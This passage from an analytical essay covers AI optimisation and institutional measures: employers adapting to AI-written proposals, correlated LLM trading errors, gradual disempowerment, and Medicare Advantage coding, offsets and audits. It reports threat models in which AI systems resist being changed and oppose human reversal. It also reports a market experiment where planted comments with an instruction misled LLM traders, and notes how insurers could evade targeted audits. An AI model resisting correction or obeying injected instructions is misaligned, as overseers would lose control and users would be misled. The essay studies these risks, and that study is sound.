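Real employers did adapt. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5.8 million applications on the same website over eight months, before and after the site introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so the researchers could compare them with workers who lacked access. Using the tool made letters 1.3 standard deviations more tailored to the job, and workers who had previously written generic letters gained most.

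After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. The link between a worker's reputation score, which reflects past jobs and reviews, and a reply strengthened by 22%. Employers began to discount tailored letters within a month, and experienced employers did so more than others. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed. (OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so the website's tool may not have caused all of the change in employers' behaviour.)

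When tailored letters lost much of their value, thousands of employers turned to reputation instead, without a regulator telling them to. This is evidence that institutions can adapt when a measure fails, rather than simply collapse. But the change hurt some applicants. Employers gave 36% less weight to tailored letters written without the website's tool, compared with 70% less for letters written with it, so people who still wrote their own letters lost part of the reward for doing so. Relying on reputation also makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job, and newcomers' share of applications rose from 13% to 21% in Galdin and Silbert's data.

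Two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026) support the general finding. Language models improved the letters of weaker applicants most, but did not bring applicants more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

Employers on Freelancer.com were well placed to make this repair. They bear the losses from their own bad choices, they find out within days whether the work is any good, and the website already had another measure they could use. An insurer that pays for a doubtful diagnosis may never find out that it was wrong. How quickly institutions repair their measures therefore probably depends on how soon the people who rely on a measure notice that its failure has harmed them.

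### Could AI measure outcomes better?

Christiano's first two steps assume that AI will remain better at pursuing what is easy to measure. But AI can also make more things measurable. Galdin and Silbert, for example, used a language model to score proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had understood the task. Its scores agreed with a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores agreed with each other. Paying people to read millions of proposals would have been impractical.

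In the same example, however, the careful scores stopped predicting completion after ChatGPT's release because the proposals no longer depended on the worker's ability. Closer reading could not recover information the proposals no longer contained. An employer would learn more by using software to test a sample of the worker's code, provided the worker had written it without help or could use the same help on the job. Better AI should therefore make institutions safer where it can observe the outcome itself, or something closely tied to it that the optimiser can't rewrite. It will help much less if it only reads optimised documents more thoroughly.

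It also matters whether people can inspect AI systems that pursue a proxy. Clarke argues that people who tamper with measures in human institutions tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, a system of crime statistics that police departments used to judge performance. Such tampering might be harder to detect in machine-learning systems. In the comments on Clarke's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that researchers can examine the inside of a machine-learning system more easily than a human brain. Another commenter objected that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, but that it is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post.

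Both points are reasonable because they concern different kinds of access. An outside auditor with a copy of the software could run it on thousands of test cases, which nobody can do with an editor. Without that access, the auditor may learn less than they would have from talking to the editor. Shah also accepted that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution.

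### When many agents make the same mistake

If a thousand hospitals or traders make unrelated mistakes, many of the mistakes cancel out. If they all use similar software, the mistakes may point the same way. Ross and colleagues use the same equation for traders as for billing agents, with the gap now lying between a share's price and its true value. If the remainders (the parts of the agents' actions that don't respond to the gap) have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average remainder across N agents is:

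(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as more agents join, but the second part stays the same however many there are.

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios to estimate how much of the variance in their remainders would not cancel out when averaged. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, of which 0.010 would persist however many models were averaged. Averaging eight models would reduce the variance to about 0.003 if they were independent, but only to about 0.011 with the measured correlation.

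Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Capability scores and shared ownership together explained 47% or 58% of the variation in these correlations, depending on the capability test, but shared ownership made no significant difference. Buying models from several companies might therefore give less protection than expected.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are far from independent. The remainder may also reflect sensible trading rather than a mistake. The scenarios varied in recent price movements and analysts' views as well as in the gap, and two good traders might respond to these in the same way. If weaker models respond more randomly, the added noise alone will make their remainders less correlated.

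Ross and colleagues then let language models trade a single share in simulated markets. The share's true value rose from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Each market mixed one kind of language model with "noise traders", simple programs that buy and sell at random. The more language models took part, the more closely the price followed the true value. The models' behaving alike did no harm when they had accurate information.

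The result reversed when every model read eight comments in each round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. Suppose the price is 100 and the true value has just risen to 120. A trader who cuts 120 by 25% gets 90 and sells, when it should buy. In markets made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in markets with only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction 42% of the time, less often than if it had guessed.

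The experiment shows that agents can do damage together when they trust the same false information. It doesn't quite show that better models make a system riskier. Each market used only one kind of language model, so Ross and colleagues did not compare a market of strong, similar models with one of weaker, more varied models. The comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so a model that followed instructions would do badly. The claim that better models add risk comes from combining the two experiments, and three models in a simple market are too few to establish it.

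The extension to medical billing has even less support. Ross and colleagues describe how hospitals' software might inflate bills in the same way everywhere while insurers' software refuses claims in the same way, but they present no billing data. Their formula also fits billing poorly, because it assumes that remainders average zero. Hospitals all earn more by coding more, so their remainders could be positive on average even if every hospital used different software. This upward bias would not cancel out, but it would come from the payment rule rather than from similarity between models.

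Similar models could still add to the problem. If several hospitals' coding programs propose the same unsupported diagnosis, and the insurer's program accepts it for the same reason, neither side's software will reveal the mistake. Ross and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which models agreed on roughly 60% of incorrect answers. To test this in billing, researchers could give the same patient records to several coding and auditing programs and count how often they made the same error.

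The Flash Crash of 2010 is one real example of a shared failure. Trading programs that followed similar rules wiped nearly $1 trillion off share values, but everyone noticed at once and prices soon recovered. A shared error that raised hospital bills by 1% a year would cause much less alarm, so it might last longer.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Christiano's scenario starts with bad measures, while *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts with why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately control them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so these people can bargain, refuse or leave.

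If AI does most of the work, institutions will lose this second reason to look after people. AI will also follow existing bad incentives more effectively. The damage could then spread. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their profits to influence the law, and the new laws could increase their profits. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if enough institutions drift away from people's interests together, people could permanently lose their influence and perhaps the means to survive.

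Hospital billing is a small example of how relying on people can limit exploitation. Hospitals missed some of the money for specific heart-failure codes because they couldn't get the details from their doctors. Many of the doctors were probably just busy, rather than trying to protect the public. Hospitals that use scribes depend less on doctors for these details.

For evidence on a larger scale, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments live on income from oil or other resources and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments often respond less to what their citizens want, though this is not inevitable. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Resource wealth also differs from AI because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army.

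Medicare doesn't fit the theory well. Most of its members have retired, so the economy no longer depends on their labour, yet the government spends heavily on their care. Votes can evidently protect people whom employers don't need. A defender of the theory could reply that votes work because officials, judges and soldiers carry out the results, and that this might change if AI did those jobs. That argument is coherent, but no country has tested it.

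Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who see what is happening and organise against it. Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause customers to withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, fear of losing influence to AI could produce strikes, bans or political conflict long before AI could replace most people.

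Opposition of this kind has already made some insurers pause their automatic cuts to doctors' bills, and it threatens the funding of Medicare's prior authorisation pilot. In both cases, doctors and patients could feel the cuts or refusals directly. People are less likely to protest against extra diagnoses that slightly raise everyone's premiums.

Christiano allows for opposition but predicts that it will be badly aimed, because people will sense that something is wrong without knowing what. Jedlička doesn't show that opposition would succeed, and accepts that social conflict could itself be severely disruptive. The objection is therefore a reason to think a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but it doesn't show that a good outcome is certain.

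### What could make the damage permanent

Clarke lists five reasons why people might fail to reverse course. Each company or government may fear falling behind if it alone gives up its AI systems. Those who profit from the systems may influence regulators. People may honestly disagree about whether things are getting worse, since most published measures will be improving. Society may become unable to function without the systems, and the systems may resist being changed.

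The first three reasons are familiar from other problems and well supported by evidence. Climate change, for example, has involved competition between countries, lobbying and arguments about the facts. These three can delay a repair for decades but don't prevent it forever. In a comment on Clarke's essay, Shah likewise expects permanent damage to come mainly from dependence and resistance.

Farming may be the best precedent for dependence. It arguably made early farmers' lives worse than those of hunter-gatherers, but it produced more food, and people lost the skills they would have needed to go back. A hospital that dismissed its human coders would face a milder version of this problem. It could train new ones, but that might take years, and the hospital would lose money in the meantime.

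Clarke also uses the British colonisation of New Zealand as an example. Māori chiefs each needed guns because their rivals had them, and trade with the British made them better off at first. Later the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. The case shows how a series of reasonable bargains can end in a loss of control. However, the British had aims of their own and the power to pursue them, so the case provides little evidence about whether badly chosen measures could have the same result without such an opponent.

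In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to undo the changes because almost everyone acting in the world, including AI systems, would not want them to. The changes would therefore be permanent only if AI systems were more powerful than people and opposed a reversal. Evidence that billing software exploits payment rules is not evidence that AI systems will meet either condition.

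Before then, the outcome depends largely on whether institutions can repair their rules as fast as optimisers find ways around them. If a regulator can close ten loopholes a year and companies find eight, none will accumulate. If AI raises the number found to 30, the regulator will have a backlog of 100 after five years, unless AI also allows it to close 30 a year. Researchers could look for early signs of trouble by recording when companies begin to use a loophole, when the regulator learns of it and when the regulator closes it. If the delays between these events grew longer in many unrelated institutions as AI spread, there would be some evidence for Christiano's fifth step, which is now conjecture.

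## Redesigning what is measured and paid

Besides closing loopholes one at a time, a payer can change which evidence counts towards payment, or make less of the payment depend on that evidence. Medicare has tried some of these changes and rejected others, and each tends to push exploitation somewhere else.

### Accepting less evidence

From 2027, CMS will exclude most diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews when it calculates Medicare Advantage risk scores. These reviews don't identify the visit that a diagnosis came from. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) reports that insurers submitted 88.8 million unlinked chart review records in 2023. For about 85% of them, CMS could find no visit by the same patient to the same provider within three days. Either the insurer hadn't reported the visit or there was no visit.

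CMS's fact sheet *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) estimates that the exclusion will cut payments by an average of 1.53%, or roughly $8 billion. Insurers can recover some of this by linking the diagnoses to visits. About 13 million of the records matched a visit, which the insurer could name. For the others, it could report the missing visit and attach the diagnosis. Insurers have until at least the end of January 2028 to link diagnoses for the 2027 payments.

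A commenter warned CMS about this. CMS answered that it wanted better data, not a particular reduction in scores. That aim is sensible, because an insurer would have to make a much more specific false statement to invent a visit than to submit a stray diagnosis.

The rule has an exception for members who have just switched from another Medicare Advantage insurer, since the new insurer may lack the old one's visit records. Without the exception the cut would have been 1.78%, so the exception is worth about $1.3 billion to insurers. It also gives them a reason to concentrate their remaining unlinked reviews on these members.

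CMS will also ignore diagnoses from audio-only visits, but expects this to have no effect on average payments because its guidance already required a face-to-face visit. CMS will identify audio-only visits by a billing code, so it will miss any that the provider doesn't mark.

Health risk assessments still count, so an insurer that finds vascular disease in an old chart and can't link it to a visit can send a clinician to the member's home to record the disease again. According to MedPAC, chart reviews and health risk assessments together accounted for about half of all coding intensity in 2023. Banning both would still leave the other half, which comes from practices such as paying doctors for each diagnosis they confirm.

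### The update that CMS dropped

In January 2026, CMS also proposed to recalibrate the risk model by re-estimating how much each condition adds to the cost of care. The current weights are based on 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending. The new ones would have used 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending.

Newer data would have lowered many of the weights because doctors in traditional Medicare now record more diagnoses. Suppose they once recorded kidney disease only in patients who cost an extra $4,000 on average. If they now record milder cases too, the average might be $3,000, and a payer that keeps the old weight pays $1,000 too much for each diagnosis. CMS found that heavier coding in traditional Medicare was the main reason the old and new weights differed. The weights for kidney and lung conditions would each have fallen by about 14%.

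Insurers' one good technical objection was that the proposed weight for skin conditions rose by 43% because spending on skin substitutes was extremely high in 2024, before Medicare cut what it paid for them. When CMS repeated the calculation with skin substitute prices 90% lower, the weight rose by 9.5%. But the average Medicare Advantage score changed by only 0.1%, so the flaw affected how CMS would divide the money between insurers much more than the total.

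CMS maintained that the new weights were sound, but dropped them in April to give insurers more time to adjust to V28, which it had just finished phasing in. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* (2026) describes a large lobbying effort against the proposal, including thousands of identical letters to CMS. The proposed changes to the model and a related adjustment would have cut payments by 3.32%. The final version cut them by 1.12%, a difference of more than $11 billion.

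Part of that difference came from a related adjustment called normalisation. CMS divides every risk score by the projected average score in traditional Medicare, so that a general rise in coding doesn't raise payments. If ambient scribes added diagnoses at the same rate in both programmes, this division would eventually cancel their effect on the average payment. CMS had planned to base its projection on five years of scores, but it left out the earliest year after insurers objected, and the divisor for 2027 fell from 1.083 to 1.079.

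That small change raises payments by about 0.4%, or nearly $2 billion. CMS had a reasonable argument for it, since growth in scores might slow. But a setting worth that much gives insurers good reason to lobby over the formula as well as to search for diagnoses.

### The same cut for every insurer

CMS also reduces all Medicare Advantage scores by 5.9% to offset heavier coding. Two hypothetical insurers have equally sick members, and the correct payment for each member is $12,000. One insurer codes as traditional Medicare does, and the other codes 20% more.

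| Insurer | No cut | 5.9% cut | 9.3% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes at the norm | $12,000 | $11,292 | $10,884 |
| Codes 20% above it | $14,400 | $13,550 | $13,061 |

With the 5.9% cut, the honest insurer receives 0.941 of the correct payment and the heavy coder receives 1.129. An insurer has to code about 6.3% above the norm to receive the correct payment. A 9.3% cut would cancel the extra coding on average, but the honest insurer would lose $1,116 per member and the heavy coder would still gain $1,061.

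However large the cut, the heavy coder receives 20% more than the honest insurer. An additional diagnosis keeps 94.1% of its value after the current cut. A uniform cut therefore recovers money for Medicare but does little to discourage coding. It also reduces the payment for members with no diagnoses, whose scores nobody could have inflated. Some commenters asked CMS to apply the cut only to the part of the score that comes from diagnoses, but CMS replied that the law requires it to adjust risk scores.

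Others proposed tiers, with larger cuts for insurers that code more. This is fairer, but the boundaries create new incentives. If the cut were 6% for insurers that coded up to 15% above the norm and 15% for those that coded more, an insurer at 14% would receive 1.07 times the correct payment and one at 16% would receive 0.99. Heavy coders would reduce their coding to just under the boundary, and modest coders would have a reason to increase theirs towards it.

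A sliding offset would avoid the boundaries, but it would need a reliable way to tell heavy coding from real illness. MedPAC's demographic measure is a fair approximation for the whole programme, but it could be badly wrong for a single insurer. Suppose an insurer's members really are 10% sicker than other people of the same age and sex. The measure would count the difference as coding, and a full offset would take away the extra money for their care. Each insurer's total payment would then depend only on its members' demographics, and insurers would again profit from avoiding sick people.

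CMS kept the uniform minimum for 2027, which it judged sufficient based on its analysis. MedPAC has recommended since 2016 that Medicare deal with the sources of extra coding before applying an offset. Under its proposal, Medicare would ignore diagnoses from health risk assessments and use two years of diagnoses instead of one. The second change would help because a lifelong condition that a doctor in traditional Medicare failed to record in one year would still count if it was recorded in the other. A uniform or tiered offset would then remove any remaining difference. If the earlier steps brought the heavy coder in the table from 20% above the norm to 8%, the offset could be smaller and would harm the honest insurer less.

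### Paying only for conditions that someone treats

Another option is to count a diagnosis only if someone is treating it. MedPAC argues that a condition found in a health risk assessment should not raise payments if it does not appear in the record of any later visit that year, because there is then no evidence that anyone is managing it. The advantage is that an insurer that found heart disease during a home visit would have to arrange care for it before collecting the money, though this is an argument rather than a trial result.

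An insurer could easily satisfy the rule if a cheap treatment were enough. If one $150 follow-up appointment made a $3,400 diagnosis count, the insurer could pay for an appointment for every doubtful diagnosis and still make a large profit.

Tying extra payment to treatment could lead hospitals to do more harm. Suppose an insurer paid an extra $3,000 for anaemia after childbirth, but only if the mother had a blood transfusion, and a transfusion cost the hospital $500. The hospital would gain $2,500 by treating a mother who would have recovered without a transfusion. Like an exaggerated code, the procedure would affect her bill, but it would also expose her to medical risk. Insurers would also lose their best evidence of overcoding, because they could compare anaemia codes with transfusions only because the number of transfusions did not depend on the extra payment.

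The insurer could remove the profit by paying exactly what the transfusion costs. But it would then be paying for each service, and nobody would have much reason to economise. Linking payment to treatment is safest when the treatment is too expensive or unpleasant to give without a medical reason, as with dialysis. It works much less well for conditions that doctors only need to monitor, and it underpays for patients who decline treatment.

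### Data that the payee doesn't write

Researchers have used several kinds of outside data to detect inflated coding. MedPAC cites a study that used prescriptions to control for differences in health and found that Medicare Advantage risk scores grew about 1% a year faster than traditional Medicare scores between 2008 and 2015. Another study adjusted for differences in death rates, among other things, and estimated coding intensity at about 8.4% in 2014.

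CMS could use such data to improve a sliding offset. If an insurer's members had high risk scores, high death rates and abnormal laboratory results, they would probably be sick. If they had high risk scores but normal death rates and laboratory results, the insurer would probably be coding heavily.

Prescriptions are a good check partly because they don't affect how much insurers are paid. If each prescription for a cheap cholesterol drug earned the insurer an extra $1,000, more members would soon be taking it. Death rates are much harder to exploit, but they are little use for tracking conditions such as depression or arthritis that make people ill for years without killing them.

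It also helps if the data don't pass through the insurer. In 2019 MedPAC recommended creating a way for doctors and hospitals to send their claims directly to Medicare's contractors. An insurer would then have less opportunity to add or omit information. But it could still pay doctors to record more diagnoses, and it may own the practice where they work.

A payer could go further and have independent clinicians examine a random sample of members. Medicare pays an average of $16,242 a year for each Medicare Advantage member, so an insurer with 100,000 members receives about $1.6 billion. Examining 2,000 of them at a hypothetical $500 each would cost $1 million. If the difference between a member's reported and examined scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the payer could estimate the insurer's average exaggeration to within about 0.02, which is easily precise enough to identify an insurer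 whose scores are 20% too high. The main weakness is that members could refuse, and those who agreed might be healthier than the rest.

The condition weights already come from traditional Medicare records, which insurers don't control. But MedPAC warns that the people who remain in traditional Medicare may become less representative as others leave. CMS could instead estimate the weights from insurers' records. The weights would then reflect how insurers code, but insurers' software would help set the prices of the diagnoses it looks for.

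### Making payment depend less on the measure

When a measure becomes easy to exploit, a payer does better with a larger fixed payment and a smaller reward for the measure. Under a global budget, a hospital receives a fixed sum for all its care in a year, so an extra diagnosis earns it nothing. A payer can also combine a fixed sum with some payment tied to the measure.

In the earlier example, a bowel operation earned the hospital $17,000 without a complication and $25,000 with one. If a fixed budget replaced 80% of the payment for each stay, adding acidosis to the record would earn an extra $1,600 instead of $8,000, which might no longer cover the cost of the software and the disputes with insurers. But the hospital would also have a reason to turn patients away. If it spends $12,000 on each additional patient with a complication, it would lose $7,000 by admitting one, instead of gaining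 $13,000 as before.

If the payer bases next year's budget on how sick this year's patients appear from their codes, upcoding still raises the hospital's income, just a year later. If the payer bases it on the local population, the hospital can save money by letting patients go elsewhere.

Paying doctors a salary removes their incentive to bill visits at a higher level, but a hospital that earns more from the higher code can still set targets or buy software that suggests that code. A salary also gives doctors less reason to see an extra patient at the end of the day.

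Medicare Advantage provides large-scale evidence about capitation. Some of the 12% to 16% that its insurers appear to save on standard benefits must come from avoiding waste, but spending figures can't show how much comes from withholding useful care. Taxpayers haven't received the saving. When Medicare began paying private plans by capitation in 1985, it set payments at 95% of its own costs and expected to save the other 5%. But according to MedPAC, its total payments to them have never been lower than what traditional Medicare would have cost.

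Capitation removed the insurers' reason to provide unnecessary visits, but gave them a reason to record more diagnoses and to attract members who cost less than their risk scores predict. MedPAC estimates that attracting such members, known as favourable selection, costs Medicare more than twice as much as the extra diagnoses.

Contracts that pay a medical practice a share of the insurer's capitation revenue also give its doctors an incentive to code more diagnoses. MedPAC found that a disproportionate share of the heaviest-coding insurers were in California and Florida, and that these insurers used such contracts more. This is consistent with the large rise in risk scores after doctors joined corporate practices, but it doesn't prove that the contracts caused the heavier coding.

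Limiting how fast risk scores can raise payments is a partial solution. Medicare does this for accountable care organisations, groups of doctors and hospitals in traditional Medicare that keep a share of any savings they make. These groups still record diagnoses less intensively than Medicare Advantage insurers do. The limit doesn't fully explain the difference, because the groups also lack some of the insurers' methods of finding diagnoses, such as chart reviews. The limit also underpays a group whose patients really become much sicker.

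### Searching for better rules in a simulation

Since a change that stops one kind of exploitation can encourage another, it would be useful to test rules on simulated hospitals first. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* does this with a program called Medi-Sim, which repeats three steps over 200 periods:

1. Patients arrive with a true level of severity, and the hospital chooses a billing group for each of them.
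2. Care teams decide whom to accept, delay or refuse, and how much effort to put into treatment.
3. The hospital collects its payments, pays penalties for any exaggeration that audits find, and gives bonuses to the teams with the best performance scores.

Each team adjusts its behaviour in the direction that increases:

U = α(revenue − cost) + β(health) + θ(bonus) − fatigue

Here α is how much the team responds to money and β is how much it responds to patients' health. The simulated coder weighs the extra revenue from a more severe billing group against the likely penalty and an ethical aversion to exaggerating.

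The results illustrate the danger of weak incentives. When α and β were both zero, the hospital upcoded only 1.4% of cases, but the teams refused 54% of complex patients and 30% of simple ones. With a strong profit motive (α of 0.8 and β of 0.2), upcoding rose to 23%, while refusals fell to 18% of complex patients and none of the simple ones. Reversing the two values produced little upcoding and few refusals, but left the hospital with almost no money.

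More frequent audits cut upcoding under balanced incentives from 64% to 0.1%, but more than doubled the teams' preference for simpler patients. Larger bonuses strengthened the negative correlation between teams' performance scores and their patients' true health, from −0.45 with no bonus to −0.84 with the largest.

The researchers then used a language model to search for better rules. They wrote the rules as short programs that a person can read line by line, which is what they mean by "policy as code". The model started from a library of nine programs and edited details such as the size of the bonus or the weight on waiting times. The simulator ran each new version and gave it a score:

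fitness = average return − 0.06 × violations − 0.25 × variance

Violations include upcoding, long waits and refusing urgent patients. The variance term penalises programs with erratic results. In the main experiment, the return weighted the hospital's reputation and the logarithm of its funds equally. The search ran for 200 rounds, and the researchers tested the best program on simulated patients that the search had not used.

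| Program | Upcoding | Patients refused | Average wait | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written to maximise profit | 75.8% | 6.8% | 1.78 | 7,288 |
| Best starting program | 0% | 5.8% | 1.67 | 5,446 |
| Found by the search | 0% | 3.3% | 1.73 | 5,481 |

Compared with the profit-maximising program, the new one eliminated upcoding, halved refusals and kept three-quarters of the money. But the best starting program had already eliminated upcoding. The search improved on that program by reducing refusals and bringing in slightly more money, though waits became slightly longer. When the search started from only a neutral program, it never found a better one.

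A more serious problem is that the search could edit the simulated coder's decision rule as well as the hospital's policies. The winning program subtracts 100 points from any billing group that exaggerates severity by more than a set amount, so the coder never chooses such a group. A payer can't rewrite a real hospital's motives this way. A hospital trying to prevent upcoding could put a similar limit into its own coding software. The experiment supports that use better than it supports a new payment rule.

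The same search can also increase upcoding, which rose from 75.8% to 80.7% when the search maximised profit alone, with no penalty for violations.

The simulated teams follow fixed formulas, so they can't find a loophole that nobody anticipated. The researchers checked that Medi-Sim reproduces the direction of nine known patterns in health care, but they did not fit it to data from any real hospital. A harder test would have a language model play the hospital and look for loopholes, as in SocioHack, and would give the program that designs the rules no control over the hospital's responses.

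### Accuracy against resistance to exploitation

A more detailed measure usually predicts costs better, but every distinction that affects payment can be exploited. For example, the insurers that coded most heavily reported diabetes with acute complications twice as often as traditional Medicare did for similar people. Under V28, CMS therefore pays the same amount for diabetes with or without complications.

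Suppose two-thirds of people with diabetes have no complications and each cost an extra $1,000 a year, while the other third have complications and each cost an extra $4,000. The payer spends the same total under each of the three sets of prices below if everyone codes honestly.

| Price without and with complications | Gain from adding a false complication | Profit on a patient without complications | Profit on a patient with complications |
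|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 and $4,000 | $3,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $1,500 and $3,000 | $1,500 | $500 | −$1,000 |
| $2,000 and $2,000 | $0 | $1,000 | −$2,000 |

Accurate prices give insurers no reason to avoid anyone, but they reward exaggeration most. A single price makes exaggeration pointless, but an insurer then gains $3,000 whenever it replaces a patient who has complications with one who has none. In every row, the rewards for exaggerating and for replacing a patient add up to $3,000, the true difference in cost, so the payer can only choose how to divide that sum between them. If software makes complications easy to add, and insurers find it hard to avoid sick members, flatter prices will do less damage. The payer can escape the trade-off only by confirming the complications with evidence that the insurer doesn't control.

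V28 has greatly reduced coding intensity. MedPAC estimates that Medicare Advantage scores for 2024 would have been about 18% above the norm under the old model and 9% above it under V28. Scores fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points among insurers that had been 20% to 25% above the norm, but by only 1.6 points among those that had been up to 10% below it. V28 therefore reduced scores most for the heaviest coders, as a tiered offset would, without requiring regulators to decide which insurers to penalise. Its effect on individual insurers was less consistent. Three that had been 14.5% to 14.9% above the norm under the old model were 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% above it under V28.

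The improvement may not last. MedPAC found that coding intensity grew faster between 2014 and 2015, while CMS was phasing in an earlier model that had also removed some heavily coded diagnoses. MedPAC's projections for V28 don't specifically account for insurers adapting again. The figures also cover only coding, not whether insurers now try harder to avoid people with complicated diabetes.

A programme that CMS proposed in November 2026 may let it study both effects. The programme would start in 2029, run for ten years and require Medicare Advantage insurers in 12 states to take part. *A Tale Of Two Quality Programs* (2026), an article by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, says it would test new approaches to risk adjustment. If CMS chose the states at random and tracked members' health with data that insurers don't report, it could learn whether a flatter formula reduces exaggeration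 by more than it encourages insurers to avoid the sick.

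## Audits, penalties and faster repair of rules

Audits and penalties change the consequences for insurers and hospitals that still exaggerate diagnoses after a new payment formula changes how much they earn by doing so.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose an exploiter gains G. With probability *p* the payer finds out, takes back G and charges a fine F on top. The exploiter keeps G with probability 1 − *p* and loses F with probability *p*, so on average it makes:

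(1 − p)G − pF

Exploitation therefore pays unless *p* is greater than G/(G + F).

If the payer only takes its money back, F is zero and the threshold is 1, so exploitation is profitable for an insurer unless auditors catch every case. If the insurer has to repay three times what it gained, F is 2G, and exploitation stops being profitable once *p* passes one third. A payer that catches only 5% of cases would have to demand repayment of more than 20 times the gain.

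Software can lower *p*, the chance that a false bill is caught, by submitting more false bills, even if it does nothing to hide them. Auditors who have time to examine 500 false bills a year will catch half of all false bills if there are 1,000, but only 5% if there are 10,000.

The formula assumes an exploiter who knows the odds and cares only about money. Many hospitals would not submit a false bill at any odds, and a manager may fear prison or disgrace more than a fine. More seriously, the formula covers only conduct that a rule forbids. If the coding guidelines allow a hospital to add mild anaemia to a mother's bill, an auditor who finds the diagnosis cannot recover the payment. This makes *p* effectively zero for lawful exploitation, however many audits the payer carries out.

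### Judging an insurer from a sample

Auditors can't check the records of 35 million Medicare Advantage members by hand every year, so they take samples. If they choose members at random, every false diagnosis has some chance of being found, and an insurer can't protect itself by cleaning up only the records that look most suspicious.

Suppose an insurer has 25,000 members and has been overpaid by an average of $600 per member, or $15 million in total. Auditors check 200 members chosen at random and find $120,000 in overpayments. If the insurer repays only that, it keeps more than 99% of its gain. If the auditors extrapolate, they multiply the sample's average overpayment by 25,000 and ask for about $15 million.

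If overpayments vary between members with a standard deviation of $2,000, the 90% confidence interval for that estimate runs from about $9.2 million to $20.8 million. A payer could ask for only the low end so that it rarely takes too much, but this insurer would then keep $5.8 million of the estimated overpayment. Checking 800 members instead of 200 would halve the margin of error.

Extrapolation makes the insurer repay more of what it gained but adds no fine, so it deters only if the payer audits almost everyone.

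### Audits of Medicare Advantage payments

CMS calls its audits of risk scores Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV). It selects some of the members in an insurer's contract, asks for the medical records behind their diagnoses, and treats payment for any diagnosis the records don't support as an overpayment. In 2025 it announced that it would audit every eligible contract for every payment year, which would make an audit almost certain.

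Whether CMS can extrapolate is still unsettled. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage* (2023) made extrapolation part of the audit rules and allowed any statistically valid method. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 25 September 2025, according to *CMS Doubles Down On RADV Audit Changes* by Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises insurers. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026) explains that the court's reasons were procedural, which left CMS room to try again. CMS appealed, and on 16 November 2026 it proposed much the same policy in a broad anti-fraud rule.

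The new proposal would apply extrapolation to payments from 2018 onwards, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026) reports that CMS has started audits for 2018 to 2021, 2023 and 2024. CMS expects to issue the first findings, for 2018 and 2019, by the end of 2026.

An eight-year delay weakens deterrence even if CMS eventually recovers everything. An insurer that invested its extra $15 million at 5% a year would earn about $7.2 million before it had to repay. Unless the government charges interest, F is in effect negative.

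CMS also doesn't sample from all members. For 2020 payments, only members who rank in the top quarter on at least one of two predictive models can enter the sample, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026). The models identify members whose risk scores an audit would probably reduce most. For 2018 and 2019, the cut-off was the top tenth. CMS has good reason to target, because each audit covers only 35 to 200 members and targeting finds more money per record. But members below the cut-off face no RADV audit, so an insurer that learned how the models worked could assign its doubtful diagnoses to those members. CMS could prevent this by reserving part of each sample for members chosen at random from all members.

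Targeting also limits extrapolation. CMS can use a random sample from the top quarter to estimate how much it overpaid for that quarter, but the sample is of little use for estimating overpayments in the rest. The November proposal would let CMS extrapolate within such subgroups, which requires fewer records than an estimate for the whole contract.

Insurers have one serious objection to the method. CMS sets its prices using records from traditional Medicare, which also contain errors. Suppose 10% of the diabetes codes in those records are wrong, and diabetes adds $3,000 to a person's costs. People with the code cost an average of $2,700 extra, so CMS pays insurers $2,700 per code. An insurer with 100 codes and the same error rate receives $270,000, which equals the extra cost of the 90 patients who have diabetes. If an audit takes back the money for the ten wrong codes, the insurer is left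 with $243,000.

Insurers want CMS to subtract an allowance for such errors, called a fee-for-service adjuster. CMS refused in 2023 and again in the new proposal. The insurers' argument is sound but incomplete, because doctors in traditional Medicare also leave out many real diagnoses, and those omissions push some of the prices up. A fair adjustment would have to count both kinds of error, and it might not favour insurers.

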